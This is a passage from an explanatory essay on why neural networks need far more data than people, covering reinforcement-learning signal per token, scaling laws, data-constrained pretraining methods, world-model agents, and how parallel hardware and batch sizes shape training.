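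In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, because the text shows which token came next. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of information for most of training. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of what follows. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade, a whole attempt supplies one bit at most. Attempts by the reasoning models of 2025 often ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so they supplied less than 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. An agent that works through a million tokens before it gets a grade receives about three million times less information per token than in pretraining.

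Attempts yield even less information when a task is hard. A grade carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely before the attempt. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, each grade supplies about 0.08 bits on average, so 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each supply about 8 bits, roughly as much as three tokens of ordinary text. The model would need 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A common training method compares many attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely, which it cannot do if every attempt fails. This helps explain the hundreds or thousands of attempts per task that Patel describes.

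Later gains also take more training steps. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to achieve "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". In a log-linear climb, each equal gain multiplies the total number of steps by the same factor. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds ten points to a score, the next ten points take 9,000 more steps.

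Reinforcement learning often works well, and counting bits does not show otherwise. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency (2026)*, a blog post, describes its continuing success as a puzzle for anyone who accepted the reasoning about bits. Ord points out that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more valuable than others. For example, whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A grader can also give partial credit, which raises the limit. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models highly skilled in the areas where developers apply it, but gives them less breadth than reading about everything does.

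The limit applies to any learner that receives only a grade, including a person. But a student who gets an answer wrong can usually look at a worked solution or figure out which step was doubtful. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from using information that this kind of training ignores.

### The scaling law

For pretraining, researchers describe the joint effect of model size and data with a **scaling law**, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and many people call it the Chinchilla law after a model in the same paper:

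*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

This adds a term for model size to the earlier formula for the loss *L*. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, each of which the model reads once. *E* is now the loss that would remain if *N* and *D* were both unlimited. *A* and *B* set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

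*A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited data. The 2022 constants, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also uses, are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 4.1 billion parameters and 244 billion training tokens, the parameter term is 0.22 and the data term is 0.27. Adding these to *E* gives a predicted loss of about 2.18.

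Because β is small, a developer needs about 3,700 times as much text to make the data term ten times smaller.

### What unlimited parameters would save

Larger models reach a given loss with less data. The brain has far more synapses than current models have parameters, so its size might explain why people need so few examples. Patel uses the scaling law for a rough test of this idea and rejects it.

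Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product of *N* and *D*. A model is **compute-optimal** if its split between parameters and data gives the lowest loss for the budget. At that point, a 1 per cent increase in *N*, paid for with a 1 per cent cut in *D*, leaves the loss unchanged. The increase in *N* lowers the parameter term by α per cent, and the cut in *D* raises the data term by β per cent. These changes have to cancel:

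α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term. In the example above, 0.28/0.34 is 0.82, and 0.82 times 0.27 is 0.22.

With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1 + β/α times its old size before the loss is back where it was. Because the data term is proportional to 1/*D*^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

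(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5.

The 4.1-billion-parameter model needed 244 billion tokens, and an infinitely large one would need about 29 billion to reach the same loss.

Researchers still use the 2022 constants, but there are newer estimates. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from the paper's published graphs in 2024 and got different exponents. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula to new models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted it to small models of their own, and Liu and Gore argue on theoretical grounds that both exponents are 1/3. All of these exponents lead to a similar saving:

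| Source of the exponents | α | β | Reduction in data with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, own models | 0.365 | 0.503 | 5.6 times |
| Liu and Gore | 0.333 | 0.333 | 8 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

The uncertainty within one fit is larger than the differences between the fits. Combining the ends of the 95 per cent intervals that Qin and colleagues report for the two exponents gives a range of about 6 to 13 times.

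Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. By the 2022 formula, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would cut its data needs by a factor of about 4.5. Leading models learn from 100,000 to a million times more words than people do, so size would account for only a small part of the gap.

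The formula also gives the loss for a network trained on as much language as a person encounters. Patel's figure of 210 million words by adulthood is about 280 million tokens. With the 2022 constants, an infinitely large network trained on that much text would have a loss of 3.46. A compute-optimal model with only 90 million parameters reaches the same loss after 2.4 billion tokens, and it would converse very poorly.

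### How far the formula can be trusted

This is a good argument against expecting larger versions of present models to match people's data efficiency. It is a weaker argument about the brain, which lies far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reports that the 2022 models had between 57 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on between 0.25 billion and 318 billion tokens.

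People and language models differ even more in their ratio of data to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 runs ranged from 0.036 to 341 tokens per parameter. A person with 280 million tokens and 100 trillion synapses has about 0.000003 tokens per synapse, about 1/13,000 of the lowest ratio in that range.

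Kricheli and colleagues showed that a fit can't separate the effects of *N* and *D* if every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, because the two then rise together. Many different pairs of *A* and *B* match the results about equally well but give different predictions for models with other ratios. The calculation of what unlimited parameters would save depends on separating the two effects. In experiments with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters, fits based on more varied combinations of *N* and *D* made better predictions in 97 per cent of comparisons. The 2022 runs were varied enough to pass the test that Kricheli and colleagues propose, but that doesn't justify extrapolating by another factor of 13,000.

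The saving from size could be smaller than the formula implies. Very large networks with little data tend to **overfit**, meaning they memorise their examples and do worse on new ones. Bryant and Liu point out that the 2022 formula can't represent this, since adding parameters always lowers its predicted loss. They propose a formula with an overfitting term, which gives a best model size for any fixed amount of data. When they trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, performance peaked at around 250,000 parameters. The best size depends on how the network is trained, though, and developers have ways to limit overfitting.

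The saving could also be larger. The 2022 formula adds the parameter term to the data term, so under it an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a huge one. If larger models learn more from each token, the factor of 8.5 is too low. In the study by Christoph and colleagues, the larger models did better on rare facts, which suggests that they may, although all the models were tiny by current standards. Barkeshli and colleagues criticise the additive formula because it has little theoretical support and often fits worse than the alternatives they tried.

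Even if the formula held up to the scale of the brain, it would describe only one way of training, and a better method could change the constants. Liu and Gore expect the exponents to stay at 1/3 for networks like today's, while the coefficients depend on the design and the data. With an exponent of 1/3, halving *B* cuts the data needed for a given data term by a factor of eight, and dividing *B* by 100 cuts it by a factor of a million. A learner on Patel's "different scaling curve" might therefore have a curve of the same shape as a network's, but much lower. Frank found that children learn words faster and faster as they grow, which suggests that the shape differs too, at least for vocabulary in the first three years.

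## Using more computation to need less data

For most of deep learning's history, data was plentiful and computation was scarce, so developers tried to get the most out of each operation. Training on a token takes the same amount of arithmetic whether or not the model has seen it before, but the model usually learns more from a new one. A developer with plenty of text therefore has little reason to reuse any of it. This is partly why the datasets in the argument's first claim are so large, and their size doesn't show how little data a network could learn from.

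*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent a year. After five years at these rates, there would be about 1,000 times as much computation but only 16 per cent more text. Researchers have therefore started to ask how good a model can get on a fixed amount of data if computation is unlimited.

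### Repeating the text

The simplest method is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes lowered the loss almost as much as the same amount of new text. The benefit then shrank, and after about 40 passes, further repetition added very little.

The rule of four passes turns out to depend on scale. Qin and colleagues extended the scaling law to cover repeated text:

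*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D* + *vD*′)^β

Here *D* is the number of different tokens, *D*′ is the number of repeated ones, and *v* is the value of a repeated token compared with a new one. In their fit, *r* additional passes over the corpus are worth as much as new text *R*(1 − e^(−*r*/*R*)) times the size of the corpus. However many passes are made, they are worth less than new text *R* times its size.

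With 20 tokens per parameter, their constants give an *R* of about 6.4 for a model with 190 million parameters, 2.1 for one with 3 billion and 0.6 for one with 70 billion. Three more passes give the 3-billion-parameter model the equivalent of 1.6 new corpora, while the 70-billion-parameter model gets less than one from any number of passes. Only the 190-million-parameter model is within the range of sizes they tested. If the formula holds for larger models, repetition helps most when text is scarce and would add little to the corpora that leading companies use.

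### Regularisation and ensembles

Too many passes over the same data make a model overfit, as Kim and colleagues saw with a corpus of 200 million tokens. Making the model larger also caused overfitting. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

**Regularisation** methods discourage memorising. The one that helped most here was **weight decay**, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep raising it, so the effect of an oddity in one document fades. The best strength for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. At the step size used for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a parameter that no example supports would lose half its value in about 220 steps, compared with about 6,900 at the usual strength.

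With this change, larger models again performed better than smaller ones. The standard method would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss.

The next gain came from an **ensemble**, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained the models on the same text but varied their random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a text contains many useful clues and each model learns only some of them. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the standard method trained on 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

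An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, since every member has to process every prompt. **Distillation** reduces this computation by training one model to imitate others. Kim and colleagues had eight models generate text and trained a new model, the size of one member, on a mixture of this text and the original training text. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement in loss.

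They also tried the approach on Meta's Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, by training it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with previously published settings averaged 39.2 per cent. Some of this large reduction in data came from choosing better settings. With 4 billion tokens, the published settings gave 30.6 per cent, and smaller batches alone raised this to 34.5 per cent.

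A public contest, the Slowrun, has since taken the idea further. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, or about 75 million words, which is less than a person has encountered by age 13. They can use practically as much computation as they like. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from the company Q Labs. The entry started with an ensemble of eight models, each with 1.8 billion parameters and trained for 32 passes over the text. This ensemble already did as well as nanochat, an open-source training recipe, would with about ten times more text.

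Their method produces many models from one training run. The step size rises and falls in cycles of two passes, and they save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Large steps early in the next cycle move the parameters far enough that the next copy makes different mistakes. Each new copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token. These contain more information than the text does. Where the text has only "sofa", for example, the probabilities might show that "couch" would have been almost as good. They use a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the combined prediction.

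With 256 passes in total, the same number as the eight-model ensemble, the method raised the data saving from 10 times to 12 times. With 960 passes, almost four times as much computation, the saving reached 12.9 times, an increase of less than 10 per cent. Even a 13-fold saving is small compared with the gap in word counts between leading models and people.

Changing the training task can give smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict each next token twice, once from the normal text and once with random tokens hidden, so that the models couldn't rely on remembering one exact passage. The researchers estimate that adding this to heavy weight decay helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

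Several groups had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, need less data than ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues confirmed this at 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With heavy weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from poor settings for the ordinary model.

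The same study supports the idea that larger models learn more from each token, contrary to the 2022 scaling law. In models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the benefit of training on 400 million different tokens instead of 100 million grew with model size.

### Making new text from old

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, but documents are often related. A research paper and the program that implements it, for instance, express the same idea in different forms. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, turned these relationships into additional training text in three steps:

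1. They searched the corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects.
2. They trained a model that had already read the corpus to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. They ran this model on documents from the whole corpus and added its output to the training text.

To write a related document, the model has to infer what the original is about. Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay on espresso machines in one attempt and a promotional article comparing the city with New York in another.

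Yang and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model with 10 billion tokens of real text and a training budget of 200 billion tokens. When the real text was repeated 20 times, the model averaged 47.7 per cent on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeats with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the average to 50.0 per cent, and training on 200 billion different real tokens raised it to 53.2. The synthetic text therefore gave 42 per cent of the improvement that came from using 20 times as much real text.

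In a larger test, with 50 billion real tokens and a budget of a trillion, the recovered share was 48 per cent, measured against a model that had 482 billion different tokens, only about ten times as many. The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports a recovered share of up to roughly 60 per cent across runs that include a 6-billion-parameter model.

The budgets include only the tokens in the final training run, not the computation used for finding pairs, training the writing model and generating the synthetic text. Automated checks also found factual errors in 15.1 per cent of the synthetic documents in the smaller test and 8.7 per cent in the larger, compared with 1.8 per cent of real documents. Yang and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, so the gap might have been smaller if they had chosen the baseline's settings for 20 repeats.

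### Pretraining on cellular automata

If general skills such as tracking patterns over long distances make up much of what a model learns from text, it might also learn them from data that contains no language. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* using a **cellular automaton**, a grid whose cells all update at once. The same rule sets each cell's next value, using only its current value and those of its neighbours.

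Their grids had 12 rows and 12 columns, with ten possible values per cell. They created a new rule for each sequence by giving a small neural network random parameters. They discarded sequences that a standard file-compression program could shrink to less than half their size, because these were too predictable. They converted the rest into strings of tokens, each standing for a block of four cells, and trained the language model to predict the next token. Since each sequence followed its own rule, the model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

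After 164 million such tokens, the model trained on ordinary text. Lee and colleagues measured **perplexity**, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Models that started with automata ended with perplexity up to 6 per cent lower than models trained only on text, a difference in loss of about 0.06. They also reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. As a first stage, 164 million tokens of automata even worked better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

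Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that this advantage depended on the network's starting values. They repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model, and the automata stage improved perplexity by 5.4 per cent. They then made the spread of the random numbers that initially represent each token 50 times smaller, changing nothing else. The model with no automata stage improved by 9 per cent, and the difference between the two methods disappeared.

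They also compared the methods with the same total computation. Whether text was scarce or plentiful, no model that used part of its computation on automata predicted text better than one that used all of it on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, more passes over the text helped more than training on automata. The models also lost their ability to predict automata soon after switching to text. Mixing automata in throughout training prevented this loss but didn't significantly improve text prediction.

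The surprising result of the comparison with ordinary text may also have a technical cause. Lee and colleagues restarted the training schedule between the two stages, even when both stages used text. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart made their text-only model worse.

Adding the automata stage to a fixed amount of text still helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens, even with good starting values, but had no effect by a billion. The smaller amounts are close to the number of words a child encounters. Training on abstract data first may therefore give a network a useful prior when it will see very little language, but it doesn't reduce the data needs of large models.

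### Practising inside a world model

An agent that learns by trial and error can save more real experience than a language model can. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the agent has to make a bad move in the real environment, often many times, to learn what follows from it. An agent with a **world model**, a learned simulator of its environment, can try many of these moves in the simulator instead. A typical system works like this:

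1. The agent plays for a while and records what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. A network learns from the records to predict the next observation and reward from the current observation and action. To save work, it usually predicts a compressed description of the scene, not every pixel.
3. Starting from a recorded moment, the agent chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. The agent chooses again from there, and so on for several steps.
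4. The agent trains on the predicted rewards. A further network estimates the rewards that would come after the simulated run ends.
5. The agent returns to the real environment, and the new records correct the world model where its predictions were wrong.

If an agent starts a 15-step simulated run from each of a thousand recorded moments, it gets 15,000 steps of practice without making another real move. The runs have to be short because errors build up. If each prediction has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a 15-step run has an 86 per cent chance of containing no errors, but a 100-step run has only a 37 per cent chance.

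EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses its world model to plan. Before acting, it simulates several possible actions and devotes more of its search to the promising ones. It later reanalyzes past experience with its improved model, which produces better training signals from the same data.

Its main test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play, which is roughly how long the gamer in Lake and colleagues' Frostbite comparison had practised. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. Its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human score is 1. A few very high scores raised the mean.

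The system was very good at games that have frequent rewards and require fast reactions, scoring about 112,000 on Crazy Climber against the human 36,000. It did very badly on some games where rewards are rare, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 against the human score of about 70,000. A world model can't help an agent practise getting a reward that it has never encountered and has no reason to predict. Planning and simulated practice removed much of the gap that Lake and colleagues described, but on Frostbite, the game they chose, and eight others, the human score was still higher than that of every deep learning system in the comparison.

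Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Collecting diamonds takes thousands of decisions and requires making a series of tools. The system built its world model from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions, and then practised only inside that model. It did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. When only 100 of those hours included the players' actions, it still learned most of how actions affect the game. This would matter for robots, because video is plentiful but rarely comes with a record of the exact movements behind it.

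Dreamer 4's result shows that an agent may need little live practice, but 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play is still a lot of data. The players in the recordings also already knew what to do, so the system didn't have to discover for itself that diamonds were worth looking for or how to reach them.

Companies already use simulators of this kind for driving. Waymo trains its software on billions of simulated miles from a learned world model, and Tesla has a similar system. Developers of language models have had less reason to use such simulators, because their models mostly practise on programming and mathematics. In those fields, running a program or checking an answer usually takes less computation than simulating it with a large network.

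### Whether imagined practice counts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to using these results to show that machines learn almost as efficiently as people. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, and puts the number of games at 40 million. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the rest inside a world model, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still want to know about the 40 million. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to repeated passes over text. Byrnes accepts that both methods are useful to an engineer who is short of data, but thinks they are largely irrelevant to a comparison with people.

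One reply is that people also practise in their heads. The LessWrong post cites **hippocampal replay**, in which brain cells that were active during an experience become active again later, in the same order. If replayed experience doesn't count towards a person's total, perhaps it shouldn't count towards a machine's either. Byrnes answers that someone replaying a memory or playing chess mentally is paying little attention to the outside world, so mental practice replaces new experience and adds little to a person's total. Another commenter suggested that people might run simulations unconsciously and far faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible.

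Byrnes's answer works less well for sleep, when there is little new experience to replace. Replay in sleeping rats also runs several times faster than the original events. Even so, replay could hardly provide as much practice as in the AlphaZero example. If a person replayed experience at 20 times its original speed through eight hours of sleep every night, they would gain ten hours of practice for each waking hour, while the hypothetical AlphaZero would simulate about 400,000 games for each real one. To play 40 million games in ten years, a person would have to imagine one every eight seconds, day and night.

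Real experience and total practice therefore need separate counts. For a robot that might break something each time it fails, real experience matters more, and two hours of Atari play is a fair measure of what EfficientZero V2 needs. Total practice is more relevant to the claim that the brain is a different kind of learner, because a person who becomes good at a game after two hours can't have simulated millions of others on the way. A machine that replaces real experience with simulated practice has to run that practice on its processors, so reducing its need for data can increase its need for parallel hardware.

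## Why training runs on parallel processors

Graphics processors suit neural networks because matrix multiplication splits into many independent calculations, and a small example shows how.

### A layer as a matrix multiplication

Consider a layer with three inputs and two units. The first unit has weights 1, 2 and 0, and the second has weights 0, 1 and −1. If the inputs are 3, 1 and 2, the two sums are

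1×3 + 2×1 + 0×2 = 5

0×3 + 1×1 − 1×2 = −1

When the weights are written as a table with one row per unit, this calculation becomes the multiplication of a matrix by a list of inputs. It involves six products, which six small circuits could compute simultaneously because none depends on the result of another. Layers in large language models have thousands of inputs and thousands of units, so each layer involves millions of independent products.

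A second example passes through the same weights, and its computation doesn't depend on the first. If each example is a column in a second table, the layer processes the whole batch by multiplying two matrices. The chip also fetches the weights only once per batch, which saves time because fetching is slow.

Some of the work still has to happen in order. Each layer needs the output of the one before it, the backward pass follows the forward pass, and the next step of gradient descent can't start until the previous step has updated the parameters.

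### Six operations per parameter per token

The earlier rule that training takes about 6*ND* operations, or six per parameter for each token, comes from counting the operations in the matrix multiplications. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Backpropagation then needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One computes the slope for each weight, and the other computes how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own slopes. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, counts two operations forward and four back.

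A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, would take 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 950 years. With the work divided perfectly, 20,000 such chips would take about 17 days.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of a transformer in which each token draws on earlier ones. In a large model, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined only when the text reaches around 64,000 tokens. When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the rule applies only to those parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion per token, so training takes about 33 times fewer operations than if each token used all of them.

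Larger models usually train on more text as well. Shazeer, a Google DeepMind researcher, noted in slides for a 2025 conference that the computation needed for training therefore rises with the square of the parameter count. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs 100 times as many operations.

The number of chips needed depends on the deadline as well as the amount of text. With a thousandth of the text, a single chip could train the 100-billion-parameter model in about a year, and 20 chips could do it in 17 days. But using less text reduces the number of chips needed only if the total arithmetic falls too, which it didn't in the Slowrun contest.

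### How chips share the work

In **data parallelism**, the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Suppose four chips process equal parts of a batch and calculate slopes of −16, −12, −20 and −8 for the same parameter. They exchange these numbers, and each calculates the average, −14, which is the slope for the whole batch. All four then change the parameter by the same amount, so their copies of the model stay identical.

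Large models don't fit on one chip. Training with a common method takes about ten bytes per parameter, so a Google TPU v5p, a chip specialised in matrix multiplication, has room for at most 9 billion parameters in its 96 gigabytes of memory. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, describes three ways round this, which developers often combine:

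- Each chip stores a slice of the parameters and borrows the rest from the others just before it needs them.
- Several chips divide up each matrix, and each calculates some of the layer's outputs.
- Groups of chips hold successive layers and pass their results along, as on an assembly line.

Splitting training across chips requires them to communicate. In data parallelism, a chip has to send the same number of slopes whether it has processed ten tokens or ten thousand. If its part of the batch is too small, it spends longer exchanging slopes than calculating them. By the textbook's estimate, a TPU v5p needs at least 850 tokens per step to avoid this, so 20,000 of them would need a batch of about 17 million tokens. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) concludes that, increasingly, moving data limits speed more than arithmetic does.

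Because the chips work in step, one failure can stop them all. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model used 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 failures, about one every three hours. The system recovered from nearly all of them automatically.

### When bigger batches stop helping

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps proportionally only up to a point, so developers can't keep shortening training just by adding chips. Averaging over more examples gives a more accurate gradient, but even a perfect gradient describes the slope only at the network's current weights. Those weights have to be updated before the next gradient can be computed.

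In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a simple formula for the trade-off. The number of tokens *D* needed to reach a given loss with batch size *B* is

*D* = *D*_min × (1 + *B*/*B*_crit)

where *D*_min is the smallest number of tokens that would be enough and *B*_crit is the **critical batch size**. Dividing *D* by *B* gives the number of steps. Suppose *D*_min is a trillion tokens and *B*_crit is 10 million:

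| Tokens per batch | Total tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1 trillion | 1,100,000 |
| 10 million | 2 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 million | 11 trillion | 110,000 |

Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 10 million tokens cuts the number of steps by more than four fifths and requires less than twice as much text. Another tenfold increase cuts the steps by less than half but requires more than five times as much text. No batch size would bring the number of steps below 100,000.

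Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that this formula fits well except for very small batches. When they trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed amount of text, the loss was lowest, at 2.56, with 252 sequences per batch. It was 2.58 with 63 sequences, 2.64 with 2,016 and 2.89 with 8,064. Gradient descent therefore doesn't need very large batches to learn well, and developers use them mainly to finish sooner.

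The critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text and hardly at all with model size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found this in models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and Bergsma and colleagues confirmed it with a different method. So 100 times more text allows batches about ten times larger, but training also takes about ten times more steps in a row. Parallel hardware can therefore handle only part of the extra work by processing more examples at once.

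Zhang and colleagues defined the critical size more strictly, as the batch size that increases the text needed by 20 per cent. For 20 trillion tokens, their formula gives about 41 million tokens per batch, or nearly 500,000 steps. This is a long extrapolation, since they fitted the formula to runs that used hundreds of times less text. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula for a slightly different quantity, the batch size with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text. For 20 trillion tokens, it gives about 22 million tokens per batch, while an earlier formula from the company DeepSeek gives about 120 million. The exact batch size matters less than this spread suggests, because Schaipp found that the largest batch that wastes no more than 5 per cent of the computation is about four times the smallest. Actual runs are in the same range. For example, Foreman's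 group at Argonne National Laboratory trained a model on 7.77 trillion tokens in 154,391 steps, an average of 50 million tokens per step.

The critical batch size also changes during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, took saved copies of a model from different points in its training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, to find the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. This limit was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that grew accordingly, it reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43 per cent fewer steps.

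A better training method can raise the limit further. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), models trained with Muon, a newer version of gradient descent, kept improving as the batch grew, with final batches of up to 75 million tokens, while models trained with the standard version did not.

### How GPUs and transformers took over

Researchers were trying neural networks on GPUs in the early 2000s. In 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford used a GPU to train a network with 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. Their program ran up to 70 times faster on the GPU than on an ordinary dual-core processor.

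The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. It had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two GPUs made for video games. In that year's ImageNet competition, its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, most language models were **recurrent networks**, which read a text in order and update an internal summary after each word. The summary after word 1,000 depends on the summary after word 999, so a GPU can't compute both at once. In training, a transformer can process every position in a text at once, because the whole text is already available and each position draws directly on the earlier ones rather than on a running summary. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as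 a main reason for the design. Their best translation model trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

### The hardware lottery

Given this history, today's methods may have won because they suited the available chips. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

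Hooker's main example is neural networks. Backpropagation and most of the other components existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to large matrix multiplications. Deep networks became practical only after researchers began using graphics processing units (GPUs). In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with a small number of GPUs. Large datasets such as ImageNet also appeared in this period, so hardware wasn't the only change, but the example does show that a good method can look like a failure for decades when the available hardware doesn't suit it.

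It is harder to show that hardware is holding back a better method today. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which makes them expensive to develop. Nobody knows whether they would have beaten standard networks on suitable chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that diffusion language models may be at a similar disadvantage. I find this example weaker, because these models usually use the same transformer layers and train on the same chips as standard language models.

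In a 2020 comparison, transformers had an advantage over recurrent networks that didn't come from running faster. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the predictions of models with the same number of parameters, without counting speed. Both kinds predicted words near the start of a passage about equally well, but the recurrent networks stopped improving after about 100 tokens, while the transformers kept getting better.

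Recurrent designs have since come back, with their mathematics changed to suit existing GPUs. Mamba, introduced in 2023, updates its summary *h* with a rule of the form *h*_new = *a* × *h*_old + *b*, where *a* and *b* depend on the current token. Two such updates combine into one update of the same form, so a GPU can combine many pairs at once, and ten rounds of this reduce 1,024 updates to one. One of the Nvidia models in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* mixes Mamba layers with attention.

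Companies also design chips to suit research ideas, as Google did with its TPUs for neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to help shape future hardware instead of only reacting to it. But according to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to build for methods that already have customers.

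A method that learned from one example at a time would be at a particular disadvantage on current hardware, because it would leave most of a GPU idle. The absence of such methods from leading systems is therefore only weak evidence against them. Their supporters would still have to show that they work better, perhaps first on small problems where speed matters less.

### Many processors, one stream of experience

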